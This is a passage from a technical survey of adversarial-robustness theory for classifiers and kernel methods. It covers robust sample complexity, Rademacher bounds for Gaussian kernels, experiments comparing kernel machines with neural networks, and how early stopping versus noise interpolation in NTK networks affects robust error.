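Take 3k points and keep only the classifiers that are fragile at exactly k of them. Choose one of these classifiers at random and let the data be uniform over the 2k points where it is robust, all with label +1. The chosen classifier then has robust error 0. After k examples, a proper learner has seen at most k of the 2k points. It must output a classifier that is fragile at k points, and it does best if those are all points it hasn't seen. At least half of the unseen points are among the 2k, so on average at least k/2 of the fragile points are too. The average robust error is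 therefore at least 1/4, which implies a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The constant classifier +1 has no fragile points and makes no errors on these data, but it is not in the class, so only an improper learner could output it. To make proper learners fail at every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on into one class. Each construction has its own points, and its classifiers are wrong on the points of every other construction. The combined class still has VC dimension 1.

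They also prove that every class with a finite VC dimension has an improper robust learner, for any adversary. When some member of the class has robust error 0, their learner works as follows:

1. It minimizes the robust training error on many small subsets of the training set, each with a size proportional to the VC dimension, and collects the resulting classifiers.
2. It adds every allowed perturbation of every training example to the data, then merges points on which all the collected classifiers behave identically, so that a finite number remain.
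3. It applies boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. Under any weighting, at least one collected classifier errs on less than a third of the total weight.
4. It outputs the majority vote of the selected classifiers, which is correct on every perturbation of every training example.

A small part of the training set determines this vote, so the vote is unlikely to fit the remaining examples by luck. Let V be the VC dimension and V* the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. To reach a robust error of η, the learner needs on the order of VV*/η examples, up to logarithmic factors. For linear classifiers V* is proportional to V, but in general it can be nearly 2^(V+1).

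Montasser and colleagues (2019) and *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) both describe the sample complexity of improper learning as sometimes exponential in V, but the exponential comes from the upper bound. The lower bound in the 2019 paper uses a "robust shattering dimension" that is never larger than V. The paper leaves open whether this dimension also determines how many examples are sufficient. Robust learning does not require a finite VC dimension. For example, if the class contains all functions and the adversary can move any input anywhere, only the two constant classifiers are worth considering, and one example is enough to choose between them when some classifier has robust error 0.

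### Networks too small to be robust

All these results concern the number of examples needed. A network can also fail because it has too few weights to represent any robust classifier, and then no amount of data helps. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen even when a linear classifier makes no errors on clean inputs and inputs of different classes are well separated.

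Suppose the inputs lie at the 2^(d−1) corners of a cube of side 1 in the first d − 1 coordinates, and each corner has an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is h for positive inputs and −h for negative ones, so its sign classifies every clean input correctly. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε between h and 1/2 can change the last coordinate of every input to 0. The ε-balls around different corners still don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but it has to store the label of every corner. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most polynomial in its number of weights, so an architecture that can represent a robust classifier for every labelling needs a number of weights exponential in d.

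Fitting the training set robustly takes a much smaller network, and Li, Jin and colleagues show that a moderately oversized one is enough. If the data lie on a surface of dimension k, much smaller than the input dimension d, a network of size exponential in k is enough for robust test accuracy, though the worst case still requires exponential growth in k. These results concern the hardest distributions with the assumed separation, and real images may be far easier.

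In *Why Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting Both Happen in Adversarial Training*, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li (2023) use the difference between what clean and robust accuracy require to explain why some networks, such as the adversarially trained VGG-19, do much better on clean test images than under attack. They assume that a network of moderate size classifies clean data well and that the n training points are well separated. A correction can then be added around each training point so that the network classifies every input in that point's ball correctly. The correction vanishes a short distance outside the ball. Each correction needs on the order of d weights, so all n need on the order of nd.

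The resulting network has no robust training errors. Its clean test error barely changes, because new inputs rarely fall inside the balls around the training inputs, and its robust test error stays close to the original network's. Li and Li also prove that, for one type of structured data, adversarial training leads a two-layer convolutional network to such a solution. For larger networks and real images, the construction shows that a network of moderate size can represent such a solution, but not that training finds it.

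## How the kernel enters the clean bound and the robust bound

The clean bound for a kernel method depends on the kernel only through the values K(xᵢ, xᵢ). The robust bound also depends on how fast K changes as its two inputs move apart.

### The clean bound

For the functions with RKHS norm ‖f‖ ≤ W, the opening section reduced the clean complexity to a single inner product, which gives

Rad(M(0)) = (W/n) E‖v‖, where v = Σᵢ σᵢ K(·, xᵢ)

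The labels drop out because yᵢσᵢ is also a fair coin flip. Expanding ‖v‖² produces terms σᵢσⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). Those with i ≠ j average to zero, so the average of ‖v‖² is Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ). An average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, and therefore

Rad(M(0)) ≤ (W/n) √(Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ))

The vector version of Khintchine's inequality shows that the true complexity is at least 71% of this bound for any kernel and any data.

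### Adding the gradient

For a Euclidean attack of small radius ε, the worst-case margin is approximately

min { y f(x′) : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε } ≈ y f(x) − ε‖∇f(x)‖₂

For a linear classifier this is exact. For other functions it leaves out curvature. (An ℓ∞ attack replaces ‖∇f(x)‖₂ with the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.)

If K is smooth enough, the reproducing property extends to derivatives. The partial derivative of f in coordinate j is then an inner product, ∂ⱼf(x) = ⟨f, ∂ⱼK(x, ·)⟩, and the squared norm of ∂ⱼK(x, ·) is the mixed second derivative of K at (x, x). *General reproducing properties in RKHS with application to derivative and integral operators* (2025) proves this in one dimension and stresses that the mixed derivative must be continuous, a condition that some earlier papers omit. *A Structure-Preserving Kernel Method for Learning Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) proves it for partial derivatives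 on all of d-dimensional space and covers the Gaussian kernel.

The derivative kernel is the d × d matrix D(x) whose (j, k) entry is the mixed derivative ∂²K(u, v)/∂uⱼ∂vₖ at u = v = x. According to *Probability error bounds for approximation of functions in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2020), the j-th partial derivatives of functions in an RKHS belong to another RKHS, whose kernel is the mixed derivative of K in coordinate j, and their norms in that space are no larger than the norms of the original functions. We can therefore bound the gradient term by repeating the clean calculation with a different kernel.

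One obstacle is that the margin contains the length of the gradient rather than its coordinates. Vector contraction, a standard inequality for Rademacher sums, replaces each length with the sum of its d coordinates, gives every coordinate its own coin flip, and costs a factor of √2. The result is

Rad(M(ε)) ≲ (W/n) [ √(Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ)) + √2 ε √(Σᵢ tr D(xᵢ)) ]

where tr D is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. This derivation is an illustration built from standard tools, not a published theorem. The sign ≲ stands for the missing curvature.

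### A Gaussian kernel at two widths

For the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x) is 1 at every width s. The derivative kernel has 1/s² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its trace is d/s². The two bounds are

clean: W/√n  robust: (W/√n)(1 + ε√(2d)/s)

For images of 28 × 28 pixels (d = 784) and ε = 0.3, the robust bound is 3.38 W/√n at s = 5 and 1.59 W/√n at s = 20. With the same W, the narrower kernel (s = 5) needs about 4.5 times as many examples to reach the same robust bound, although the clean bounds are identical for equal n.

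But W is rarely the same at both widths. A wide kernel treats distant inputs as similar, so separating them can take a larger norm. Suppose the target is a function that scores +1 at one prototype image and −1 at another, a distance r away. The simplest such function is a multiple of the difference between the two kernel functions centred at the prototypes, and its norm is

W = √( 2 / (1 − exp(−r²/(2s²))) )

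The table evaluates this for r = 10, which is a root-mean-square difference of about 0.36 per pixel.

| Width s | Norm W, which is also the clean bound × √n | Robust bound × √n |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.41 | 8.14 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 5.13 |
| 7.5 | 1.84 | 4.76 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 4.93 |
| 20 | 4.13 | 6.58 |

The clean bound is lowest for the narrowest kernel, and the robust bound is lowest near s = 7.5. Of s = 5 and s = 20, both bounds are lower at s = 5, because the wider kernel needs 2.7 times the norm. If that ratio were between 1 and 2.12, the clean bound would still be lower at s = 5, but the robust bound would be lower at s = 20. For example, when the prototypes are 20 apart, the ratio is 1.6, and the robust bound is 3.59 at s = 20 and 4.77 at s = 5.

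The clean bound keeps improving as s shrinks only because this target involves just two points. When the kernel is so narrow that its value between any two of the n training inputs is near zero, a function whose score at each input equals that input's label has a norm of about √n. The clean bound is then 1, which is vacuous.

### Where the derivation overstates the adversary

The linear kernel K(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩ can be used to check the derivation because its adversarial complexity is known. Its derivative kernel is the identity matrix, with trace d, so the derivation gives an adversarial term of √2 εW√d/√n. The direct calculation, in the form used by Vilucchio and colleagues, gives εW/(2√n) for a Euclidean attack. The derived term is therefore too large by a factor of 2√2·√d, or about 79 for d = 784. A linear function has the same gradient at every input, so the adversary's effect depends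 on only one random quantity, the sum of the n coin flips. Vector contraction replaces that sum with nd separate flips.

The Gaussian formula can be just as loose. No function in the class has a slope greater than W/s. *Minimax Optimal Rates of Estimation in Functional ANOVA Models with Derivatives* (2017) uses the same argument to limit each partial derivative. An attack therefore lowers each margin by between 0 and Wε/s, which adds at most Wε/(2s) to the complexity. When n is below 8d, or 6,272 examples, this limit is smaller than the gradient term.

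For very narrow kernels the formula fails badly. For each example, the worst-case margin times its coin flip is at most plus or minus f(zᵢ) for a single point zᵢ in the ball around xᵢ. If κ is the largest kernel value between points in different balls, the clean calculation then gives

Rad(M(ε)) ≤ (W/√n) √(1 + nκ)

With s = 2, n = 10,000 and all training inputs at least 10 apart, this is 1.08 W/√n. The gradient formula gives 6.94 W/√n.

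Curvature causes an error in the other direction. At s = 5, it can lower a margin by up to 0.003W more than the first-order formula allows. This error is small, but it doesn't shrink as n grows, while W/√n falls to the same size at about 100,000 examples.

Even with exact complexities, we could not tell which kernel has the lower error, because the tightness that Yin and colleagues describe holds for a whole class, not for the function that training selects. In the two-prototype example, the score is positive exactly where the first prototype is nearer, whatever the width. All five rows of the table therefore describe the same classifier, with the same clean error and the same robust error, although the robust bound varies from 4.76 to 8.14.

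Another way to bound robust error ranks the kernel widths differently. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) keeps the complexity of the original class and accounts for the adversary through the smoothness of its functions. For the Gaussian kernel, a bound of this kind counts a training example as an error if its clean margin is below γ + Wε/s, and adds the clean complexity term 2W/(γ√n). The bound does not depend on the dimension, and its complexity term is the same for both errors. In the two-prototype example, the largest usable γ is 1 − Wε/s, so widths can be compared by W/γ. This ratio is 1.67 at s = 5 and 4.40 at s = 20, and it is lowest near s = 4, compared with 7.5 under the other robust bound. Both robust bounds favour a wider kernel than the clean bound does, but how much wider differs considerably between them.

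### Perturbing the features instead of the inputs

The gradient appears in the bound because the adversary moves the input, and the score is a nonlinear function of the input. The score is linear in the features Φ(x), so an adversary who moves the features is much easier to analyse. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary add any vector of norm at most δ to Φ(x), including vectors that correspond to no input. For the squared loss, the worst case has an exact formula:

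max (y − ⟨f, Φ(x) + h⟩)² = (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², over all h with ‖h‖ ≤ δ

The penalty for robustness is now the RKHS norm, which also limits the clean complexity. For classification, the margin falls by δ‖f‖ on every example. As with linear classifiers, an equal reduction on all examples adds at most δW/(2√n) to the complexity. For a kernel with K(x, x) = 1, the robust complexity is then at most (1 + δ/2)W/√n. At a fixed δ, a kernel that represents the target with a smaller norm improves both bounds, so one kernel can serve both.

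If the real threat is a change to the input, the width matters again. Moving the input by ε moves the Gaussian features by

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ = √(2 − 2 exp(−ε²/(2s²))) ≈ ε/s

With ε = 0.3, δ is 0.06 at s = 5 and 0.015 at s = 20, so protecting against the same change to the image requires a δ four times as large with the narrower kernel. The feature adversary can do everything an input adversary with that ε can, so a guarantee against the feature adversary also covers the input adversary.

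Ribeiro and colleagues prove this relation correctly, but their table of equivalent radii mistakenly uses the squared feature distance for the Gaussian kernel. At s = 5 and δ = 0.06, the table implies protection up to ε = 1.23, but the correct value is 0.30.

They tested the method on Abalone, a regression dataset on the age of shellfish. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean.

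| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack, ε = 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature adversary, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature adversary, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature adversary, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input adversary, Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input adversary, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

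Kernel ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus a multiple of ‖f‖². Training against the feature adversary with δ proportional to 1/√n is more robust than kernel ridge regression, without lowering the clean score. However, the best setting against the ℓ∞ attack is δ = 0.1, which lowers the clean score by a third. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend a δ that shrinks with n for clean data and a fixed δ for robustness.

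The models trained against input attacks are hardly better than ridge regression, even under the kind of attack they were trained for. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature version is easier to optimize. That is plausible, since directly minimizing the worst-case input loss should at least produce a model that does well on that loss. The experiment is therefore evidence that the feature method is practical, but it provides little evidence about how robust a model trained against input attacks could be with a better optimizer.

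### Training a kernel machine against input attacks

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, train against input attacks by using the first-order expansion as a training objective. For two classes, the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))) and an ℓ∞ attack, they minimize

Σᵢ [ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ ] + (λ/2)‖f‖²

This problem is convex in f. Its solution is a weighted sum of the kernel functions K(·, xᵢ) and their derivatives. Computing the solution's norm requires the mixed second derivatives of K between all pairs of training inputs, so K must be twice differentiable. The objective is an upper bound on the linearized loss rather than on the true worst-case loss, because it ignores curvature.

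The gradient terms require a lot of computation. On ten-class Fashion-MNIST, which has 28 × 28 images of clothing, ordinary training with the logistic loss took about 30 seconds, while adversarial training took about 86,000 seconds (24 hours). The ten-class version is also no longer convex, because it restricts the solution to fewer coefficients.

On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, the adversarially trained Gaussian model had 88.4% accuracy on clean images and 82.4% under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 20/255.

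### Experiments on kernel choice

Yadav and colleagues also compared kernel machines with neural networks on five image datasets (Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST, the digit dataset QMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10) and three tabular ones. On images, they ran projected gradient descent with 100 steps and an adaptive version of it from the AutoAttack suite, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. They added SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone, to detect models whose gradients are unreliable for constructing attacks.

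Two kernels recur in the results, the Gaussian and the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖/s), which has a sharp corner at x = z. For each model, Yadav and colleagues chose the width and the other settings by clean validation accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent under ℓ∞ projected gradient descent. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet is a much larger one, both with ordinary training.

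| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Laplacian, square loss | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian, hinge loss | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Laplacian, logistic loss | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
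| Gaussian, hinge loss | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines are far more robust than the networks at similar clean accuracy. On KMNIST, WideResNet beats every kernel machine in the table by at least 8 points at a radius of 8/255 and falls behind only at larger radii. So Yadav and colleagues' claim that kernel machines are consistently more robust than networks with ordinary training does not hold at small radii there.

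Clean accuracy poorly predicted robust accuracy among the four kernel machines. On Fashion-MNIST, their clean accuracies differed by about 2 points, while their robust accuracies at 20/255 differed by 40. On KMNIST, the Gaussian kernel with the hinge loss had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy at 20/255.

The loss can matter more than the kernel. On KMNIST at 40/255, the Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy with the logistic loss and 12.5% with the square loss. For the hinge loss, the paper's text gives 16.2%, but its detailed results give 3.9%. The Laplacian kernel with the logistic loss kept only about 12%. In the bounds, these losses differ only in how fast each changes with the margin.

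Yadav and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, with the square loss:

- **Width.** With the Laplacian kernel, narrower kernels were generally more robust under strong attacks, even where their clean accuracy was lower. With the Gaussian kernel, the pattern was less regular and depended on the dataset.
- **Smoothness.** The Matérn family of kernels runs from the Laplacian to the Gaussian as its smoothness parameter ν goes from 1/2 to infinity. With width and ridge penalty held fixed, robust accuracy fell as ν rose on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, with no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST.
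- **Ridge penalty.** Small and moderate values of λ made little difference. Large values helped against strong attacks on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST and cost clean accuracy, but brought no consistent benefit on SVHN.

The best setting for clean error was often not the best for robust error. The gradient bound favours wide, smooth kernels for robust error, but the results for width and smoothness went against this. The Laplacian kernel is the extreme case, because its corner makes the derivative kernel infinite and the bound then gives no guarantee. Yet it was usually more robust than the Gaussian kernel.

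One likely reason is that the bound fixes the size of the margins, while a classifier's decisions depend only on which score is highest. As a kernel narrows, the nearest training examples dominate the weighted sum, and the model approaches a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its scores may change steeply or be close to zero, but its decision changes only when the input moves closer to an example of another class, which can require a large change to the input.

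The attacks may also be weaker against narrow kernels, whose gradients nearly vanish away from the training data. SPSA found fewer errors than projected gradient descent on the models in the table on which it was tried. This is only limited evidence that the attacks were strong enough, because SPSA also relies on small changes in the output. Projected gradient descent did overstate the robustness of a related model that approximates the Laplacian kernel with 50,000 random features. On KMNIST at 8/255, that model's accuracy was 84.6% under projected gradient descent but 30.1% under SPSA.

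A recursive feature machine changes the kernel. It trains a kernel machine, measures the directions in which the scores change most, stretches the inputs along those directions, and trains again. On SVHN, with a Gaussian kernel of the same width, this raised clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5%. The learned kernel also had higher robust accuracy than the fixed kernel at a perturbation size of 2/255 (56.6% versus 53.9%), but lower robust accuracy at 8/255 (21.3% versus 34.4%).

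On the tabular data, the kernel that did better without an attack did not always do better under attack. At the smallest attack budget, on inputs that satisfied the attack's validity checks, the learned kernel beat the fixed one on the Phishing dataset without an attack (95.2% vs. 92.6%) and under attack (63.5% vs. 31.1%). On the Adult dataset, the learned kernel was better without an attack (80.8% vs. 72.4%) but worse under attack (38.0% vs. 51.2%).

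## Error rates for a fixed kernel, with and without fitting the noise

In the Gaussian-width example, the complexity bounds favoured a wider kernel for robust error than for clean error. A minimax rate describes the error itself. It gives the smallest error that any method can guarantee over a class of target functions as n grows. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, derive such rates and apply them to very wide networks, whose training follows a fixed kernel. One kernel attains the best possible rate for both errors if training stops early, but the robust error grows with the sample size if training continues until the network fits the label noise.

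### The best possible rate

The setting is regression. The inputs fill the unit cube [0, 1]^d with a density bounded away from 0 and infinity, and each label is f*(x) plus noise, where f* is the unknown target. For an estimate f̂,

clean error = E (f̂(x) − f*(x))²

robust error = E max { (f̂(x′) − f*(x))² : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε }

Both compare f̂ with f* instead of with the noisy label, so a perfect estimate has clean error 0.

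The achievable error depends on how smooth f* is. For a whole number s, a function has Sobolev smoothness s if the function and its derivatives up to order s all have a finite average square. For other values of s, the definition uses the function's Fourier transform F, which describes the function as a sum of waves:

‖f‖²ₛ = ∫ (1 + |ω|²)^s |F(ω)|² dω

A larger s penalizes high frequencies ω more heavily. Hou and colleagues put a fixed limit on this norm and prove that the best guaranteed robust error is of order

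ε^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The hidden constants depend on s, d, the norm limit and the noise level. The second term is the well-known clean rate, which appears because robust error is never below clean error. The attack radius and the sample size appear in separate terms.

The first term is present even when the estimate equals f* exactly. Suppose f*(x) = ax in one dimension. An attack moves the prediction by aε while the target stays at its old value, so the robust error is about a²ε². A flatter estimate would move less under attack but would be wrong on unaltered inputs. The lower-bound proof shows that an estimate either has a large clean error or varies within each ball about as much as f* does. Functions with s below 1 can change by as much as ε^s over a distance ε, which gives a term of ε^(2s). Smoothness beyond s = 1 doesn't improve the rate past ε², because even a linear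 function changes in proportion to ε.

Part of the first term is therefore variation in the true function between x and x′, which the fixed target counts as error and no amount of learning removes. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, use an estimator for which the average of the largest (f̂(x′) − f*(x′))² in the ball is at most of order ε^(2s) plus the clean rate. Here the target moves with the input, so at s = 1.5 and ε = 0.1 the attack term is 0.001 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

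The same two terms appeared in earlier work on Hölder classes, which limit how fast the derivatives of f* change at every point rather than on average. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024) studied the largest error over all inputs. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) extended the analysis to average errors and more general attacks. It also showed that, with squared loss and equal weights on the two parts of the TRADES objective, the objective minus the noise variance is within a factor of 5 of the robust error.

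For d = 2, s = 1.5 and ε = 0.1, the attack term is 0.01 and the clean term is n^(−0.6). Ignoring constants, they are equal near n = 2,150. Ten times as many examples would cut the clean error from 0.010 to 0.0025, but the robust error would fall only from 0.020 to 0.0125, and it stays above 0.01 at any sample size.

### One kernel, stopped early

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network is K(x, z) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(z)⟩, where the gradients are with respect to the network's weights. It measures how much a training step on z changes the output at x. The NTK normally changes during training, but it stays almost constant in a wide enough network, so training by small gradient steps on the squared loss gives the same predictions as a kernel method. Hou and colleagues arrange the initial weights so that the network starts at f = 0.

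Let λ be an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by n. After training time t, the network has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the labels' component in the corresponding direction. Smooth patterns tend to have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first, and it fits point-by-point noise last. Hou and colleagues stop at

t* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d))

In the example with n = 2,150, this is about 100. By then the network has fitted 63% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 and 1% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.0001.

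The RKHS of the NTK for ReLU networks on the unit cube is the Sobolev space with s = (d + 1)/2, up to constant factors in the norm. For d = 2 that is s = 1.5, the smoothness in the example. The proof that early stopping is robust starts from

robust error ≤ 2 · (clean error) + 2 · E max (f̂(x′) − f̂(x))²

and bounds the last term by a constant times ε^(2·min(1, s)) ‖f̂‖²ₛ. Early stopping keeps the expected norm of f̂ bounded as n grows, so the total has the same order as the minimax rate.

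The stopping time doesn't depend on ε, so the same kernel and the same trained network attain the best clean rate and the best robust rate at every radius. This is the main evidence against a general need for two kernels. The result depends partly on the method, however. Peng and Yang (2025) fit a separate polynomial in each small region of the input space, and they have to change the size of the regions for strong attacks.

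The theorem rules out a difference in rates between the two errors, but it ignores constant factors, so the best kernel for each could still differ. This weakens the evidence for a fixed radius, where the attack term makes up most of the robust error once n is well above 2,150 in the example. Two kernels with robust errors of 0.02 and 0.05 at every large n would both have the optimal rate, although the first is clearly better.

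The step from kernel to network also needs enormous width. If m is the width of the narrowest layer, the bound on the difference between the two predictions shrinks like m^(−1/12) √(ln m). For m = 100,000 that factor is 1.3, before constants, so the theorem guarantees little for networks of that size. Real networks may follow their kernels more closely than the bound implies.

The early-stopping theorem also requires s > d/2. For small colour images with 3,072 coordinates, the target would need more than 1,536 derivatives. When s ≤ d/2, the target can be unbounded. An example in two dimensions with s = 1 is a function that grows like log(−log‖x − x₀‖) near a point x₀. Its average square is finite, but it has no maximum. Any estimate whose clean error goes to 0 must also grow without limit near x₀. An adversary with a fixed radius ε can then move many inputs towards x₀, so the robust error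 grows without limit. Hou and colleagues prevent this by removing all frequencies above 1/ε, which cuts off the peak. They prove that no method can attain the robust rate at all radii without knowing ε. In this case clean and robust error require different estimates, even if neither estimate fits any noise.

### Training until the network fits the noise

As t goes to infinity, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, the function of smallest RKHS norm that passes through every training label. Hou and colleagues prove that if the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and nε^d tends to infinity, the robust error of this interpolant is at least a constant times log(nε^d).

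The quantity nε^d is, up to a constant, the number of training inputs the adversary can reach. The function equals f*(xᵢ) plus the label's noise at each of them. The adversary can move the input to the training point with the largest noise, and the largest of k Gaussian values is about σ√(2 log k) in size. The proof uses only that the function passes through the labels, so it applies to every interpolant, whatever its norm.

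The table continues the example with d = 2, s = 1.5 and ε = 0.1, for evenly spread inputs. The early-stopping columns give the rates without constants. The last column gives the typical squared value of the largest noise within reach, for σ = 0.3.

| n | Clean error, stopped early | Robust error, stopped early | Training inputs within reach | Largest squared noise within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
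| 2,150 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 68 | 0.59 |
| 21,500 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 675 | 0.97 |
| 215,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0106 | 6,750 | 1.36 |

The growth is slow, and it depends on unbounded noise. With wrong class labels instead of Gaussian noise, the robust error can't exceed 1, but it can get close. If 5% of the training labels are wrong and a classifier fits them all, a ball with 68 training inputs has a 97% chance of containing at least one mislabeled input.

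Fitting the noise with an ordinary kernel also increases the clean error. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) shows this in fixed dimension for kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space. If a function's training error is a fixed fraction below σ² and its norm is not much larger than that of the minimum-norm interpolant, its clean error stays above a positive multiple of σ², however large n becomes. The NTK interpolant's clean error therefore stops improving, and its robust error grows.

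The divergence also holds at finite training times above n^(6/d + 1). This threshold is only a time by which the divergence must have occurred, although Hou and colleagues say that they characterize precisely when it occurs. In the example with n = 2,150, the threshold is about 2 × 10¹³, compared with an optimal stopping time of 100. For similar kernels on a sphere, Haas and colleagues prove that the clean error is already stuck after a time of order n^(1.5), or about 100,000. Neither theorem covers times between 100 and 100,000.

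Hou and colleagues computed the exact NTK predictions over time for a sine wave in one dimension, a similar function in five dimensions, and a diabetes dataset with ten features. They measured the error at perturbation radii of 0 (the clean error), 0.02 and 0.05. The error first fell and then rose in every case, including at radius 0. The robust error rose steeply in one dimension and levelled off at a high value in the other two cases.

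They take all these curves as confirmation of the lower bound, but the bound can't explain the five-dimensional one. With 400 examples, the largest sample size they report for a repeat of this experiment, fewer than one ball in a thousand contains a training input at ε = 0.05. The increase in five dimensions probably comes from ordinary overfitting, which also raises the clean error.

In another experiment, a network with 100,000 hidden units learned from 10 one-dimensional examples. At the best stopping time, its output was a smooth curve close to f*, but by the end of training the curve had sharp peaks at the noisy training points. Predicting at randomly shifted inputs, discarding the extreme values and averaging the rest kept the robust error stable in one dimension, but this defence worked badly on the five-dimensional and medical data.

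### A kernel with spikes

An interpolant can have a clean error that goes to 0 if it leaves the smooth curve only very close to the training points. Haas and colleagues build such a function by adding a narrow spike to an ordinary kernel. Hou and colleagues use the version

K(x, z) = K_NTK(x, z) + h exp(−‖x − z‖/γ), with h = n^(−1/5) and γ = n^(−3/d)

The spike is so narrow that it is almost 0 between any two different training inputs. On the training set it therefore adds h to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. If A is the NTK matrix and Y the vector of labels, the interpolant has coefficients

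α = (A + hI)⁻¹ Y

These are the coefficients of kernel ridge regression, which doesn't fit the labels exactly. Away from the training points, the spikes vanish and only the ridge prediction remains. At training point xᵢ, the spike adds hαᵢ, which is the difference between the label and the ridge prediction.

For d = 2 and n = 2,150, the width γ is 0.00001, while neighbouring training inputs are typically about 0.02 apart. A random clean input falls within one width of a training input about once in 1.5 million cases. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can reach 68 spikes from almost anywhere. So the clean error goes to 0 while the robust error grows at least like log(nε^d), as Hou and colleagues prove for training times above n^(6/d + 1). They describe the robust error in their introduction as infinite after a finite training time, but the bound in their theorem is finite for every n and grows only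 with n.

Haas and colleagues show that, with a suitable spike height, the clean error falls at the best possible rate up to a factor of log² n. Judged by clean error alone, this interpolant and the early-stopped network are almost equally good.

The printed height h = n^(−1/5) is too small in higher dimensions. It corresponds to a ridge penalty of h/n = n^(−6/5) under the usual convention of averaging the squared errors. According to the theorem for kernels on a sphere, a penalty that small keeps the clean error from falling to zero when d is 5 or more. Multiplying h by n corrects this without changing the argument about robust error, because the function still passes through every label.

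The spiky kernel in the example has low clean error, but its robust error is high because training fits the noise. If training stops at t* = 100, the spikes reach only about t*h/n, or 1%, of their final height, and the prediction is nearly the same as with the plain NTK. For every n, the two kernels have the same RKHS, since the exponential spike belongs to the same Sobolev space as the NTK. They differ only in the norms they assign to functions, and the spiky kernel gives tall, narrow peaks a small norm.

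Haas and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks by adding a sine wave, with an amplitude of about 0.014 and an angular frequency of 100, to the ReLU activation function. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. Both the standard and modified networks fitted all the labels, including the noise. The modified network's test error was close to the best possible, while the standard network's was much higher.

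After training, Haas and colleagues could remove the sine wave and keep the learned weights, which left the smooth part of the function without the spikes. That part should be much harder to attack, but they measured only clean error.

### How closely a method can fit the labels

The lower bound for interpolants leaves open how much noise a method can fit safely. Peng and Yang (2026) answer this for every method that comes within a tolerance δ of each training label. With Hölder smoothness β in place of s, the best guaranteed robust error gains an extra term. It is the average over x of

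E max { (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² : xᵢ within ε of x }

where ξᵢ is the noise in label i and (·)₊ replaces negative values with 0. A method within δ of the label has to reproduce all but δ of its noise, and the adversary chooses the worst training point in the ball.

To show that fitting the noise requires no larger increase in error, Peng and Yang take an estimate with the optimal robust rate and change its values only at the training points. The clean error stays the same because a new input almost never matches a training input. Smooth versions with very narrow peaks have the same rate.

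The extra term depends on the tolerance:

- If δ is at least a suitable constant times √(log n), the method loses nothing in rate. But this is about the size of the largest noise in the whole training set, so such a method need not fit the noise at all.
- If δ is bounded by a constant and nε^d goes to 0, the extra term is of order nε^d, the chance that a ball contains a training input.
- If δ is bounded and nε^d stays above a positive constant, the robust error no longer goes to 0. When nε^d is larger than a constant times log n, it grows like log(nε^d).

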